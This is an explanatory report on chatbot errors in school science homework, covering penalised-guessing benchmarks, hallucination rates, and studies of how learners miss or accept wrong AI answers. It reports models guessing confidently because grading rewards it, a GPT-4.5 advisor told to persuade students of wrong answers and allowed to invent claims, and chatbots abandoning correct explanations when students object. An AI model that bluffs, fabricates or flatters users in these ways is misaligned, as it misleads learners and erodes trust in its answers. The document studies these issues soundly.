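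The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 9, a model that is 80% confident loses a point on average by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while a model that is 95% confident gains half a point on average.

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that the same model can answer more cautiously at 90% than at 50%. They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

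The rule can only help a model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.509, would not be a good basis for choosing which questions to skip. Researchers are trying to train this ability directly. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, trains small reasoning models to match their confidence to their accuracy, mostly on mathematics.

### How often current models guess

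Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Each has a short, exact answer that only an expert would be expected to know. One asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models can't search the web, and their instructions say it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly.

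The company reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. The name suggests the share of all answers that are wrong, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides the wrong answers only by the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives late-October figures of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

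To see what these rates would mean for homework, suppose each model answers 960 of 1,000 school science questions correctly and that its rate also applies to the remaining 40.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 24 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 4 | about 36 |
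| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 2 | about 38 |

A parent who read that a chatbot "hallucinates 59% of the time" might expect 590 wrong answers in 1,000 questions instead of 24. The gap between the models still matters, since a student would get about 15 times as many wrong answers from the first as from the last.

The hallucination rate can rise while a model improves. Suppose a model misses 100 questions, giving wrong answers to 50 and abstaining on 50. A new version answers 60 of those questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate rises from 50% (50 of 100 misses) to 75% (30 of 40), although it gives 20 fewer wrong answers.

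Rates from expert questions may not carry over to school ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models may not hold for questions of different difficulty. A model that lacks an obscure fact may have low confidence in its guess and abstain. Errors on school science questions more often come from faulty reasoning or misreading the question. A model may have high confidence in those answers, so its rate could be higher on homework. Students also rarely tell a chatbot to abstain when unsure. But a chatbot that searches the web can look up a missing fact.

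The differences also suggest that right-or-wrong grading only partly explains why models guess, because all of these companies face much the same benchmarks. The benchmarks are also changing, and AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main ranking, so a company that wants a high place there now has a reason to discourage guessing.

### The cost of declining to answer

Gemini 4 Argon gives very few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, but gets only 48% of the questions right and leaves about half unanswered or partly answered. Artificial Analysis' published score for Claude Opus 5.5 implies that it gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Someone who switched from Argon to Opus would get about 17 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones for every 100 of these questions.

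Which model scores best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Opus leads with 65 points, followed by Carbon with 58 and Argon with 48. With a penalty of 1 point, Carbon leads with 54, followed by Opus with 48 and Argon with 46. With a penalty of 9, Argon leads with about 29, Carbon has about 16, and Opus falls to around −91. That last comparison isn't quite fair to Opus, which might have abstained more if its instructions had mentioned a penalty of 9.

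School questions are much easier, so a strong model can be cautious without declining often. Suppose a student asks five questions a day, or 25 a week. A model that misses 4% of questions and almost never guesses would refuse or only partly answer about one question a week. If it missed 20%, as the weakest model did on the school science benchmark, it would do so about once a day, and many students would probably stop using it.

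These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the model declines only when it would have been wrong, but a cautious model also withholds right answers. With a threshold of 90%, a calibrated model declines to answer when its confidence is 80%, so for every 100 such questions it avoids 20 wrong answers and withholds 80 right ones. This tradeoff makes sense if a false belief does a lot of damage, but much less sense if the student was going to check the answer anyway.

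Students can also take a declined question elsewhere. When schools block AI tools, many students switch to another device, and getting around one chatbot's refusal is even easier. Suppose Argon declines 38 of the 1,000 homework questions, and the students put all 38 to a chatbot that always answers and gets half of them right. They get 19 wrong answers from the second chatbot and about two from Argon, for a total of about 21, only about three fewer than they would have got from GPT-6.2 Astra. If they take the 38 questions to a teacher instead, they avoid nearly all of these errors.

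The OpenAI paper mentions options between answering confidently and refusing, such as hedging, leaving out uncertain details and asking a question back. If a student asks which ball lands first, the chatbot could ask, "Does your teacher want you to ignore air resistance?" If the question is about winter, it could explain the Earth's tilt and leave out an uncertain figure for the Sun's height. Hedging helps only if students take notice of it, which experiments have tested separately.

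## Whether students notice wrong answers, and how such answers affect learning

A student who spots a wrong answer loses a minute or two, but one who believes it may hand it in, learn it and repeat it in an exam. *Overreliance* means accepting a system's wrong answer. The best evidence on how often learners do this, and how much it harms their learning, comes from an experiment on statistics with college students and adults.

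### A chatbot with planted errors

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics they were studying. The 177 participants worked through practice problems on a site much like an online course. They could ask the chatbot as many questions as they liked and check its answers against an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

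Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account of the study from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. The errors therefore reduced the share of right answers by at least half.

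Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the share who noticed could be higher than 15%. It can't be far higher, or practice scores would not have fallen so much. The conditions also made errors easier to notice than they are in ordinary homework, because a 14-year-old doing a worksheet with a phone has no report button or bonus, and often no textbook open.

But the fall in practice scores is a poor guide to the harm from an ordinary chatbot. The researchers aimed the errors at the topics of the practice problems, so anyone who believed the chatbot was likely to get those problems wrong. A model with a 2% error rate would mislead students in this way far less often. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the comparison didn't rest entirely on random assignment, and the researchers used statistical methods to separate the effect of the errors from other differences.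 A gap of 30 points or more is hard to explain by such differences alone.

Undetected errors also lowered learners' *self-efficacy*, their belief that they can do the work, possibly because those who failed a problem blamed themselves instead of the chatbot.

Nobody has shown that the 15% applies to school students. If it did, a class that gets three wrong answers a day, as in the earlier example, would report about one of the six it gets every two days and miss the other five.

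### Why learners did not check, and who lost most

Many of Li's participants compared a reply with what they already knew and looked further only if the two conflicted. Others were new to statistics and assumed the chatbot knew better. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), adds from earlier research that learners also miss errors because they are overloaded and because they put finishing the task ahead of learning from it.

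The errors didn't affect everyone equally. People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in practice scores. With 177 people split into this many groups, some of these differences could be due to chance, and it isn't clear why women's scores dropped more.

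The result for prior knowledge is the most believable because a separate experiment also found it. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students either Python or game theory and gave two thirds of them access to a GPT model while they studied. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try a problem before asking, to question the model's replies and to correct its mistakes. Students who did these things scored higher on an exam taken without AI, while those who mostly copied did little better than students who had studied without AI. The researchers didn't assign anyone to copy or to check, so part of the difference may be because stronger students are better at both checking answers and taking exams.

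Weaker students may also receive more AI errors, as they did in the German statistics exam. If they notice fewer of them too, a class average will understate how many errors they receive and overstate the share they notice.

### Two earlier studies

In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), Krupp, Steinert and colleagues gave 39 university students with a background in physics four hard problems based on the physics olympiad for school students. Twenty-seven could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 12 could use a search engine. The ChatGPT group rated many of the replies as good, neutral or bad, and two physicists judged ChatGPT's replies for correctness.

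The students rated 47% of the replies as good, but the physicists judged only about 22% correct. The paper's abstract describes this as students wrongly taking nearly half of the solutions to be right, and its results give a "false-positive rate" of 57%. The 57% figure seems to leave out the neutral ratings. At most about 22 of every 100 replies could be both correct and rated good, so at least about 25 of the 47 good ratings went to wrong replies. About 78 of every 100 replies were wrong, so students rated at least about a third of the wrong replies as good.

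Both groups scored poorly, averaging 1.0 out of 12 points with ChatGPT and 1.8 with search, a statistically significant difference. Krupp and colleagues concede that the problems may have been too difficult to show how students normally use ChatGPT. The search group was small and mostly took part online. The chatbot also got 78% of its answers wrong, making it much less accurate than the ones students use now. The findings on how students worked may still apply. Students simply pasted in the question for 42% of their ChatGPT prompts, compared with 4% of their searches.

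The other study is one of the few with children. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, showed 26 middle school girls screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The girls judged the wrong answers correct 59% of the time. They had just heard that ChatGPT can be biased, but not that it gets facts wrong. None of the questions came from school science. The wrong answers were a long multiplication, a list of research papers and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs.

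The layout of an answer persuaded many of the girls. One thought the Google Docs answer must be right because "it labels out the steps". When asked to multiply 32,874 × 34,918, ChatGPT showed its working and gave 1,147,010. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 gives 900 million, so the answer is far too small, but 67% of the girls in one workshop accepted it. In the other workshop only 36% did, because a few girls began to work it out for themselves and others copied them. Each group had only 12 to 14 girls, so the size of this difference means little, but how it came about is encouraging, because the girls already knew how to multiply and only needed a reason to do it.

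### Who checks an answer

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 adults six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half of the time, and a web search button. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened.

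Eighty-two people checked all six answers by opening at least one page that wasn't another AI tool. Another 63 never did this, and only 54 did it for some answers but not others. People who trusted chatbots more checked less.

Feeling familiar with the topic made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when the chatbot was wrong and worse when it was right. People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more when it was chatty and used emojis than when its tone was neutral.

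Opening more ordinary web pages didn't make people noticeably more accurate. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which search results mislead, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from those results. A search for the cause of winter would work better, because most of the pages it finds are right.

*EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, showed experts the system's ratings, some with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. If experts miss more than half of the errors in their own field, it's unreasonable to expect beginners to catch most of them. Noticing an error also isn't enough if the person doesn't act on it, and the experts seldom changed their own ratings even when they disagreed with the system's.

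### Right answers given up after bad advice

A wrong reply can also lead a student to change a right answer. This matters for the many students who use AI tools to check finished assignments.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 420 psychology undergraduates answer 30 questions with two options each. Half of the questions were about physics. Each student then got an AI system's advice on five of the questions. The fifth was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always recommended the wrong option. When students talked with the AI for up to five minutes, 42% switched to the wrong answer. When the AI gave only a one-line message that named the wrong option without reasons, 17% switched.

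The researchers also varied whether the AI's advice on the first four questions had been right, and whether students saw the correct answer after each question. These are the shares of students in the conversation groups who gave up their right answer on the fifth:

| Advice on the first four questions | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
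| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned whether to trust the AI. Those who didn't see them were not clearly more careful with an AI that had been wrong four times in a row than with one that had been right, since the difference between 38% and 48% in the right-hand column could be chance. Homework is usually more like studying without the correct answers, because marks come back days later, if at all, and by then a student may not remember which answers came from the chatbot.

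The 67% is the worrying figure for good chatbots, because a student who has watched a system get everything right has good reason to trust it and is then less likely to catch a rare mistake. More accurate systems are still better overall. If the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, students see a tenth as many errors but, judging by the left-hand column, are about three times as likely to accept each one.

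These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary homework. The model, GPT-4.5, was told to persuade the student and allowed to make things up. An ordinary wrong answer comes with an explanation, but the model has no such instructions, so the effect may lie between that of the one-line message and that of the conversation. On the other hand, the students had been warned that the advisor might be wrong and told to think critically.

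A second set of experiments found a similar effect without an AI that argues. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* gave 1,372 participants across three experiments short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot they could choose to consult. According to Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary, people who consulted the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. So some of them must have given up an answer they would have got right alone. People who were better at solving unfamiliar problems resisted the wrong answers more, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

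### The novice's problem

Students usually need the knowledge they were asking for to judge whether an answer is right. A student who asks why winter is cold, for example, may not know enough to reject a false explanation.

Two smaller experiments by Jones and colleagues, with 251 students in total, show how knowledge helps students judge an AI's advice. Students first discussed a question they had answered confidently. The AI talked 84% of those who were wrong out of their answer, and 57% of those who were right, so the students had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But on the question they were least sure of, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth.

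Wrong prior knowledge can be worse than none. Many of Li's participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they believed. The table shows what would happen if a student did the same with three replies to the question about winter.

| Reply | Student who thinks winter is caused by distance from the Sun | Student with no idea | Student who understands the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, matches the misconception: "The Earth is farther from the Sun in winter." | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it |
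| Wrong, contradicts the misconception: "The Earth is closest to the Sun in January and moves fastest then, so the north has less time to warm up." | Is surprised and may check | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Right: "The Earth's tilt gives us lower sunlight and shorter days." | Is surprised and may check | Accepts it | Accepts it |

The student with the misconception may check the other two replies but not the one that repeats the mistake. That reply also does the most damage, because it seems to confirm what the student already thought.

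Surprise prompts the student to check the answer but doesn't ensure that they find the error. The second reply's statement about the Earth's orbit is true, so a student who looks up that surprising part will find it confirmed and may accept the false conclusion as well.

The table is a prediction, and no experiment seems to have compared these cases in school science. The nearest evidence comes from programs that mark students' work. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers planted marking errors. Students tended not to notice when the program marked a wrong answer as right, and they learned less. When it marked a right answer as wrong, only some students learned less. Students evidently question a mark they dislike more readily than one that pleases them. Yazan's finding about familiarity also fits the prediction,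 if some people who felt familiar with a topic had the same wrong idea as the chatbot.

Chatbots may often make errors that students with misconceptions miss. *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions* (Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt) found that the first version of ChatGPT could usually state physics and chemistry theory correctly, but often misapplied it and made many of the same mistakes as students. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, and it isn't clear whether the remaining mistakes still resemble students' own.

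Students can sometimes catch a wrong answer without knowing the right one, because testing an answer often takes less knowledge than producing it. A 13-year-old who can't explain winter may know that Australians celebrate Christmas in summer, which is enough to rule out distance from the Sun as the cause. Students can also check the units, estimate the size of a number or compare the reply with the textbook. But these checks depend on the student suspecting an error, and a fluent reply gives little reason to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also reports that AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

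Li suggests that students use chatbots only when the class is revising, not when they are first learning a concept. That would help with errors but also withhold the chatbot when a stuck student most wants an explanation.

### When wrong feedback still taught

An experiment presented at the same conference as Li's found almost the reverse. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and each learner worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group got accurate feedback from a language model, another got feedback that was wrong half the time, a third got feedback that was always wrong, and the fourth got none. Everyone answered the same questions before and after each lesson.

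Learners whose feedback was always wrong and learners whose feedback was accurate both improved significantly, and by significantly more than learners with no feedback. Repeating the same questions can't explain the difference, since the group without feedback repeated them too.

The researchers think that learners noticed the errors and thought harder because of them. Learners with entirely wrong feedback spent more time on the problems and were more confused than those with no feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners judged it to be, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising the bad feedback. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly, since they didn't assign anyone to notice or miss the errors.

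Teachers sometimes use wrong answers on purpose. In an *erroneous worked example*, students get a solution that contains a mistake and have to find, explain and correct it. Research on these exercises, mostly in mathematics, has found that they can help students learn, and that beginners tend to need someone to show them where the mistake is. A student who reads that winter happens because Earth is farther from the Sun, learns that this is wrong and has to explain why may understand the seasons better than one who only read the correct paragraph.

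Several differences could explain why errors hurt Li's learners and not Steinbach's:

- *Noticing.* Li's learners reported about 15% of the errors. Steinbach's seem to have realised that something was wrong.
- *How often the source was wrong.* Feedback that is wrong twelve times out of twelve gives itself away. The group whose feedback was wrong half of the time is not among those with a significant gain, perhaps because they couldn't tell which half to believe. Even that is far more errors than a good chatbot makes.
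- *What the learner had already done.* Feedback arrives after an attempt, so the learner has an answer of their own to compare it with. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a new idea may have nothing to compare.
- *What the researchers measured.* Li's figures are for practice problems done with the faulty chatbot at hand, and Steinbach's are for questions before and after a lesson.

Noticing probably matters most. Suppose a noticed error teaches the student an amount *g* and a missed one does an amount of harm *h*, and that the student notices a share *d* of the errors. The average effect of an error is then

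*dg* − (1 − *d*)*h*

This is positive only if *g*/*h* is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*. If students notice half of the errors, the benefit of noticing an error only has to be greater than the harm of missing one. If they notice 15%, the benefit has to be more than about 5.7 times the harm (0.85/0.15). Students are unlikely to learn that much from noticing one error, so errors in unreviewed answers are probably harmful on balance, even if errors in a well-run lesson are useful.

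Seeing the correct answer would change this. A student who misses the error but later hears the right explanation has had something like an erroneous worked example, provided they remember what they originally believed. The correction may also teach the student how far to trust the chatbot, as the correct answers did for Jones's students.

### What nobody has tested in school science

No published experiment seems to have given school students wrong answers to science questions from their own course, measured how many they noticed, and then tested what they had learned. Li's learners were college students and adults studying statistics. Krupp and colleagues studied university physics students, and all the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were also at university. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026) says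 that evidence is lacking even on whether engineering students, who use chatbots heavily, recognise confidently stated errors.

Most research with school students examines topics other than whether they notice wrong answers or how such answers affect their learning. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), a study of Greek students' attitudes and anxiety, cites work with secondary students in Morocco, Germany and China on motivation, perceptions, patterns of use and career interests. *Almighty ChatGPT?* (2026) traces how gifted secondary students come to believe that AI knows everything. Krupp and colleagues mention a physics exercise by Philipp Bitzenbauer in which students critically discussed ChatGPT's answers, but the result they report is that students found ChatGPT more useful afterwards.

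The closest attempt, *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), describes workshops for 115 students aged 8 to 18, who built their own chatbots. Whenever a student's instructions to the chatbot were vague, the software secretly rewrote its replies to be fluent but wrong. The study mainly examined how children design a trustworthy chatbot and was not designed to measure how often they caught the errors. Some of the children aged 10 to 13 built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. A survey that asks children of this age whether they "trust" a chatbot may therefore not show whether they think its answers are true.

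Younger students could be worse at noticing wrong answers than the adults in Li's study, because they know less science and have less practice checking answers. They could also be better, since they've grown up with chatbots and Li found that people with more chatbot experience reported more errors. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

The existing experiments also differ from ordinary homework in two ways. They plant errors in a large share of the answers, whereas a student using a good chatbot may see one error in 50 questions and have stopped checking by the time it appears. And they test people within the same session, so they can't show whether a student would still believe the wrong explanation of winter at the end of term, or whether a ten-minute correction later that week would be enough to change the student's mind.

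## When it is reasonable to rely on answers no teacher has checked

Students miss mistakes in textbooks too, but few people think they should stop reading textbooks for that reason. It can be reasonable to use a source that is sometimes wrong, depending on how often it is wrong, how much harm an unnoticed mistake does, and what the student would use instead.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

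*Relying* on something means acting on the assumption that it will work. Most philosophers treat *trust* as reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's influential answer, which is that people can feel betrayed when someone they trusted fails them, but feel only disappointed when something they merely relied on fails. An alarm clock that doesn't ring can disappoint its owner but can't betray them. A *trustworthy* person is competent and willing to do what others count on them to do, whether or not anyone trusts them.

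It can be reasonable to rely on a source without trusting it. Pritchard (2026) gives the example, in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, of a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits the work. A client who knows this can rely on the tax return without trusting the adviser.

Students seem to treat chatbots in a similar way, though without the audit. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but asked AI more often, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One called AI "terrible at math" but still used it when stuck at 2 a.m. Eight adults are a tiny sample, but if younger students are similar, making them more suspicious of a chatbot may not make them use it less.

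People can also rely on a source for one topic but not another. A friend may be an excellent source on their own taste in music and a poor one on politics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out. Llama 3.1 8b similarly did far better on engineering design than on the Earth's place in the universe, so a school could reasonably rely on it for the first topic and not the second.

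Philosophers disagree about whether people need a reason to believe what someone tells them. *Reductionists* require positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. *Non-reductionists* think people may believe what they hear unless they have grounds for doubt, and some philosophers allow this only for young children. Thomas Reid defended the non-reductionist view by arguing that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth. His defence doesn't cover a program trained to predict text, so it seems fair to ask for positive evidence that a chatbot is reliable.

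Students will struggle to find that evidence on their own. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* examines five common ways of judging online sources and finds that all of them work badly for chatbots. A chatbot has no standing as an authority, and it can write in an expert's style whether or not the content is expert. Checking whether a claim is plausible catches absurd errors, but a plausible claim may still be invented. Asking several chatbots adds little independent evidence. Testing a chatbot on familiar material doesn't help much either. In an example from 2023, ChatGPT explained a much-discussed philosophical argument quite well but then wrote nonsense about a related thesis that appears in only a handful of papers.

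Magnus also doubts that accuracy percentages would help, because chatbots differ and companies keep changing them. This is a good objection to a single figure for all chatbots, but a weaker one to a dated figure for a named model on a stated topic, which schools can look for.

Pritchard has a more radical objection, which would apply even to a very accurate model. A source is *reliable* if it is probably right, but *safe* only if it could not easily have been wrong. A parachute that opens 99% of the time, but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw, is reliable but unsafe. Pritchard thinks the same of generative AI, because it is accurate only by default and not out of any concern for truth. On this view, even when a chatbot's answer is true, a student who believes it without checking doesn't know it, though checking can give them that knowledge.

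The parachute example is not a very good guide to homework, because a 1% chance of death is intolerable whatever causes it, and the size of that harm already explains why nobody should jump. How easily a model could have been wrong also varies between questions. If it correctly explains what causes winter in a thousand attempts, however the question is worded, it could not easily have been wrong. Pritchard's worry applies better to questions on which the model's answers keep changing.

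### The case for using unreviewed answers

The argument in favour has three premises:

- A chatbot is right more often than the sources students would otherwise use.
- Its errors are no worse than theirs.
- Without it, students would often get no answer.

Some rather old reviews suggest that textbooks are less accurate than many people assume. Galley (2001), in Education Week, reported on a review of 12 popular science textbooks used by an estimated 80% of American middle school students. The reviewers found many errors, including a map with the equator running through Texas. *An Analysis of Misconceptions in Science Textbooks* (2010) covers the earth science in 51 secondary school texts used in England and Wales, and reports an average of one error or misconception per page.

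Errors per page and errors per answer are different measures. If a page contains 25 statements, which is a guess, one error per page means 4% of the statements are wrong. That would be higher than the 2% error rate of the best models in Schroeder and colleagues' test. However, earth science may be an unusually weak part of these books, and newer editions may be better.

No one seems to have measured how often teachers answer students' questions incorrectly. A study described in the Harvard Gazette (2013) tested almost 10,000 middle school students and the 181 teachers who taught them physical science. Most of the teachers knew their subject well. In *The impact of high school life science teachers' subject matter knowledge*, Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020) found that students were more likely to get a test question right if their teacher could answer it.

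The newest figures for web search measure Google's AI summaries instead of the web pages below them. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article from 2026, reports a test by the start-up Oumi on 4,326 searches. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, and many were about obscure facts, such as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. An ordinary science question is probably easier. Google objected that the test contained errors and didn't resemble real searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the study didn't examine whether traditional search results would have given better answers.

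Nobody seems to have given the same school science questions to a chatbot, a textbook, a teacher and a search engine. A strong chatbot probably does at least as well as a textbook on ordinary typed questions, and it can answer questions the textbook doesn't cover. A small model that gets a fifth of the questions wrong probably does worse.

Some chatbot errors are no worse than textbook errors, which can be just as fluent and just as hard for a student to notice. Hubisz (2003), in *Middle School Texts Don't Make the Grade*, found a popular book that put elephants' calls at about 400 Hz and described them as inaudible to humans. People can hear 400 Hz, which is close to the G above middle C. The elephant calls they can't hear are below about 20 Hz. But a chatbot, unlike a textbook, sometimes changes a correct explanation because a student objects to it. Errors of that kind are worse because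 they confirm what the student already believed.

Without an AI system, many students could still turn to a textbook, a search engine or a classmate. A student who has none of these at ten in the evening would leave the question blank. A blank helps the teacher see where the student got stuck, but it leaves any misconception in place.

The argument therefore justifies relying on a strong model for an ordinary question when the student has no better source at hand, but not relying on every chatbot for every question.

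### The case against

Opponents can reply that students don't notice the errors, that the same errors reach many classrooms, that nobody is accountable for them, and that misconceptions learned early tend to last.

There is good evidence that learners miss most errors, though little of it comes from school students. But people are also poor at recognising false statements from other people, according to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Missed errors are therefore a reason to want a low error rate from every source. They count against chatbots in particular only if students check chatbots less than they check other sources.

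Textbook errors spread widely too. A mistake in one of the 12 American books could reach a large share of the country's students, and *Common Earth science misconceptions in science teaching* (2012) cites evidence that many British earth science teachers rely on textbooks themselves. A company can correct a chatbot for every user at once, while a printed book may stay in use for years. But reviewers can find and list a textbook's errors more easily than a chatbot's, because a chatbot's replies vary from student to student.

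The complaint that nobody is answerable comes from what philosophers call the *assurance* view of testimony. The Conversation explains that, on this view, a person who tells someone that it is raining also takes responsibility for its being true. A chatbot can't do that. Thermometers can't either, and people rely on them, but thermometers have makers who test them, and the tax adviser's client relies on the audit. The complaint is about the people behind the chatbot, and a supplier could meet much of it by testing its product and answering for the results.

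Misconceptions can last. The Harvard Gazette reported in 2013 that many people still have the wrong idea about the seasons as adults, and chatbots can't have caused that problem so early. If most students already think winter comes from Earth being farther from the Sun, a chatbot that usually explains the tilt correctly may remove more misconceptions than it creates, though nobody has measured this. The objection that a chatbot's errors can leave lasting misconceptions is strongest for a student who didn't have the misconception before, or whose existing one the chatbot confirms.

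### Comparing expected harm

Both sides are arguing about the size of three quantities, which a simple formula combines:

expected harm per answer = chance of an error × chance that the student doesn't notice it × harm done by an unnoticed error

Suppose that two tools differ in accuracy and in how carefully students check them.

| Per 100 answers | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 2 | 5 |
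| Share of errors noticed | 15% | 70% |
| Errors noticed | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Errors not noticed | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Tool B gives more than twice as many wrong answers but leaves slightly fewer unnoticed. If every unnoticed error does equal harm, and noticed errors do none, Tool B does less harm.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 2% is close to the best models' error rate on one benchmark, and the 15% comes from adults and college students studying statistics. The 5% and the 70% are invented. Small changes in these numbers can also affect which tool ranks higher. If students noticed 25% of Tool A's errors instead of 15%, the tools would tie at 1.5 unnoticed errors per 100 answers.

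The formula also leaves out the time spent checking. If students find 70% of the errors by thoroughly checking 70 of every 100 answers, at two minutes each, they spend 140 minutes. Finding 15% the same way takes 30 minutes. Students using Tool B would then miss one fewer error in every 500 answers, but spend over nine more hours checking. Most students would be better off using Tool A, and better still if they spent some of the time saved checking the answers that matter most.

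### Why people check less as a tool improves

The pairing of figures for Tool A and Tool B reflects *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automatic system less closely when it usually works. Researchers first studied it in people such as pilots, who have to watch a system that hardly ever fails. The psychology students described earlier were similarly more likely to accept bad advice from an AI advisor they had seen get earlier questions right.

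Relying on unchecked answers is sometimes reasonable. If a thorough check takes two minutes and 20% of answers are wrong, a student finds an error every 10 minutes on average. If only 2% are wrong, finding an error takes 100 minutes, and a student can reasonably stop checking. But the habit carries over to the few questions where a mistake would be serious.

Complacency can cancel out a gain in accuracy only if students used to notice enough of the errors. Suppose the error rate falls from *e*₁ to *e*₂ and students stop checking altogether. They then miss every error, which is a share *e*₂ of the answers. Before, they missed *e*₁(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of errors they noticed. The new tool is worse only if *d* was greater than 1 − *e*₂/*e*₁. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, students must have noticed more than 60% of the old errors for the new tool to be worse. If it falls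 from 20% to 2%, they must have noticed more than 90%, which is very unlikely. Large gains in accuracy are therefore worth having even if students become careless, but small gains may not be.

A tool can become harder to check as it becomes more accurate. In Oumi's test of Google's summaries, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44). The links may still reassure students. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased people's trust even when the support was weak.

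### A definition, a calculation and a safety question

Suppose a student asks what an isotope is. Strong models rarely get such questions wrong, and the student can check the answer in a textbook glossary in seconds. The harm from a mistake is usually a lost mark, and the teacher will probably use the word again in the next lesson. All three quantities in the formula are small, so relying on the answer is reasonable.

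A graded calculation needs more care. Take the kinetic energy of a 1,200 kg car at 20 metres per second, which is ½ × 1,200 × 20², or 240,000 joules. A reply that leaves out the ½ gives 480,000 joules. The unit is right and the size is believable, so a quick look won't reveal the mistake. The student can find it in a minute by looking up the formula and redoing the calculation. The teacher will also mark the work, which limits the harm to a few marks and some days of using the wrong formula. Relying on the method is reasonable if the student checks the formula and redoes the arithmetic.

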